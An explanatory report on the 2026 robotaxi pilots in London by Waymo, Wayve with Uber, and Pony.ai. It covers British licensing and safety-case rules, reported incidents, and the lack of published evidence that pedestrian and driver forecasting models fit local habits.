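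In January 2026, Waymo was aiming to start a fully driverless service in London in the fourth quarter of the year, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*. It began a pilot with safety drivers in April, and in May it hoped to open its service as early as September, according to LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am after taking dead end* (2026). On 23 October it still planned to launch in 2026 but had given no date, according to Infostart's *Ellepték az önvezető taxik Londont* (2026).

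### Wayve and Uber's supervised taxis

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, granted private hire licences to Uber cars that run Wayve's software (Ingham, August 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

The cars began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. Wayve (2026) says riders can travel anywhere in London except the airports, and can switch to an ordinary car before the Wayve car arrives. Fifteen cars spread over a whole city will rarely pass the same crossing twice in a day, but they will pass many different ones, so their recordings are a better sample of local habits than recordings from repeated trips through one district.

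In late October, all 15 cars still had a safety driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) attributes this to how the cars are licensed. TfL licensed them as private hire vehicles, not automated ones, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible for the journey. Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless passenger services on 15 May, but by 4 September no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage. The September launch therefore doesn't show that a regulator judged the software safe to drive alone in London.

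### What Britain requires at each stage

| Stage | Main requirements in Britain |
|---|---|
| Mapping and manual driving | Ordinary law for drivers and vehicles |
| Software drives, with a safety driver | A non-statutory code of practice; the driver must be ready to take over |
| Paid rides with a safety driver, by the route Uber and Wayve took | Private hire licences for the car and the driver |
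| Software drives alone | An exemption order, official listing as self-driving, and a safety case |
| Driverless public service | All the requirements for driving alone, plus a passenger permit and local consent |

The table has no row for employee rides because the rules depend on whether there is a safety driver and whether the company runs a passenger service, not on who the riders are.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out the evidence a company needs to remove the driver. The software must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The company argues this in a safety case, a structured document that links each safety claim to evidence. Officials audit how the company develops and tests its software, assess the safety case, and then run their own spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.

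Once the pilot is running, the company must report safety-relevant events within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. It must also notify officials before making certain software changes. The department decides case by case which changes count, so retraining the forecaster on London recordings might be one of them.

For a passenger permit, the company also submits plans for running the service, protecting passengers, handling incidents and serving disabled people. The local taxi licensing authority must consent, but it is treated as having consented if it doesn't respond within six weeks, according to Wong in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*. The law firm Shoosmiths said that under the government's proposals, these authorities would consider factors including the area and hours of operation, safeguarding, insurance and accessibility.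 None of these plans or factors concerns how local people cross the road or drive. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert, so officials will soon be able to ask for more.

### Does any regulator ask for proof of local fit?

Under the British pilot guidance, companies do not have to prove that their behaviour models fit the local population. The requirements don't mention forecasting error, calibration or local pedestrians' habits. Assessors could still ask for such evidence when they examine a safety case, because the guidance relies on a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving for much of its detail.

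British officials have also adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess how automated cars behave. An examiner watching a car at real zebra crossings would see how it handles local pedestrians, but only a few of them in one drive. A car that mishandles 5% of waiting pedestrians has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no mistake with 20 of them.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a June consultation on ten draft safety principles, comes closest to requiring that cars suit the place where they drive. Under Principle 10, designers should take account of the territory where the car will operate. When a company uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, the data should come from comparable places and represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This would make it harder to rely on comparisons with American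 drivers alone.

Meeting Principle 10 would still not show that a forecaster works in London, because the principle describes human drivers and does not mention data on pedestrians. It also limits the comparison to good drivers. That is reasonable for judging how the car drives, but a forecaster must also predict drivers who break the rules. If many drivers fail to give way to pedestrians at junctions, testing a forecaster only on those who do would overstate its accuracy.

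Principle 5, that cars should behave in ways other road users understand, involves local habits more directly. People in Britain and Germany seem to expect different things of a car joining a motorway, so the same manoeuvre could meet the principle in only one of the two countries. One respondent to an earlier government call for evidence warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around an overly cautious automated car.

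The draft principles would guide the full authorisation system, which the government expects to bring into force in late 2027. They do not set conditions for the current pilots.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is also considering an assessment of automated lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This would set a national benchmark for how the car drives, but it would not test whether the car can predict what Dutch cyclists or pedestrians will do.

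### Problems reported in London

None of the problems below has been traced to a misreading of local habits.

| Problem | Company | Probable kind of cause | Could local habits be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the same dead end three times | Waymo | Map or route | Very unlikely |
| Drove through police tape | Waymo | Recognising the scene, or human error | Unlikely |
| Stopped behind a parked car | Wayve | Predicting what another vehicle would do | Possible, but no evidence |

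A Waymo car woke residents at about 4.15 on a Sunday morning in May when it turned into a narrow cobbled street and mounted the kerb while trying to reverse out. The same thing had happened twice more by Wednesday night, according to LBC. The repetition suggests a fault in the map or the choice of route, which would send any car the same way until someone corrected it. Entering the street had little to do with predicting other people's behaviour.

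In late April, a Waymo car drove through a police cordon at the scene of a double stabbing in Harlesden, west London. LBC describes the car as fully autonomous, but also reports that safety drivers were driving Waymo's cars at the start of the pilot that month, so a person may have made the mistake. If the software was driving, it failed either to detect the police tape or to treat it as a reason to stop. The change of country could have contributed through the tape's appearance rather than people's habits, since British police tape is usually blue and white and American tape is usually yellow.

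A Wayve car in Whitehall stopped behind a car parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London* relays this from a user's account in the magazine Autocar.

Of the three problems, only this one involves predicting another road user's behaviour, and local habits could in principle cause such a mistake. Suppose that 95% of cars standing in a traffic lane are queueing and 5% are parked in the source city, compared with 70% and 30% in the target city, and that a queueing car has a 20% chance of staying still for half a minute, while a parked car always does. If a car has not moved for half a minute, the chance that it is queueing is 79% in the source city (odds of 19 × 0.2 = 3.8) but only 32% in the target city (odds of 2.33 × 0.2 = 0.47). In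 the target city, a robotaxi using a model trained in the source city would keep waiting when it should go round.

There is no evidence that this happened in Whitehall. Wayve developed its system in Britain, so unfamiliar local habits are a less likely explanation than a failure to notice that the car was empty or had its lights off.

Public reports are also a poor way to find errors about local habits. People notice a car that wakes residents or drives through a police cordon, but probably not one that brakes for a pedestrian who had no intention of crossing. The pilot scheme's rules would reveal some of the more serious cases, because operators must report events that could reasonably have led to a collision, even if nobody was hurt. Needless braking usually wouldn't have to be reported. The rules apply only to driverless pilots, so they did not cover the three incidents if a safety driver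 was in the car.

### Entering other countries

Pony.ai, a Chinese company, is entering new countries faster. In August 2026 it started a service in Zagreb, Croatia, with Uber and a local company, Verne. Pony.ai supplies the driving system, while Verne owns and runs the cars. By October Pony.ai was preparing to test in London within weeks, according to UA.News' *Uber and Pony.ai plan to launch robotaxis in London* (2026).

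Croatia and mainland China drive on the right, so Pony.ai, like Waymo, has to adapt to driving on the left in London. Even if a few weeks of service in Zagreb went well, they would be weak evidence of how its software will handle London. They could show how well the software handles a European city's signs and streets, but customs about who goes first at a zebra crossing may differ in London.

Waymo also began testing in Japan in 2025 with local partners, and at that time it had no date for a commercial service. Japan drives on the left, so recordings from there could help a model learn left-hand traffic before it is used in London. They would be less useful for predicting what pedestrians do. Pedestrians in Nagoya rarely cross on red, so a model trained on them might predict that Londoners will wait when they are about to walk.

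Wayve differs from Waymo at the first stage because its system does not use the detailed local maps that automated cars have traditionally needed. This lets it start driving in a new city sooner, but the company still has to find out how people there behave.

### What companies do not publish

Waymo, Wayve and Pony.ai do not publish their forecasting error by city, so outsiders can't tell how often Waymo's crossing forecasts are wrong in London, or how much less accurate forecasts become when a model moves to a new city. The companies also don't report how often safety drivers in London take over because the software misjudged what someone was about to do. In response to a critic, Wayve said its technology is ready to interact with pedestrians, but gave no measurements.

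The Department for Transport's consultation cites research by Waymo in which its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without a driver, and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are strong results for the American cities where Waymo operates. They include the effects of good sensors and cautious driving, so they don't show how accurately the cars predict what other road users will do. The department also notes that the evidence comes from one operator and from outside the UK.

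An overall crash rate can also hide the conditions in which the cars do badly. UA.News cites research from the University of Central Florida in which automated vehicles had accidents five times as often in low light, such as dawn or dusk, and twice as often when turning. A city with more driving at dusk could have more crashes even if the software and people's habits were the same.

London will not have a useful crash rate for some time. The department decided against a numerical safety target partly because small pilots would not generate enough data. Suppose careful human drivers have one injury collision per million miles, and 15 automated cars each drive 100 miles a day for a year, or about 550,000 miles in total. Even if the automated cars had injury collisions at twice the human rate, they would still have a one-in-three chance of getting through the year without one.

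Forecasts are much easier to check, because every pedestrian at a kerb provides a test. If each of the 15 cars met 20 waiting pedestrians a day, the fleet would record 9,000 encounters in a month. A company could use these to estimate what share of pedestrians cross, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, or somewhat more if many of the encounters happened at the same few crossings. Before removing the safety drivers, it could compare that share with its average forecast for each gap length.

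The government plans to collect data from the pilots and make it public, according to Wong. The Department for Transport lists journeys, mileage, failed trips and incidents among the data that operators should provide. It does not list forecasts of what pedestrians and drivers would do, or records of what they did.
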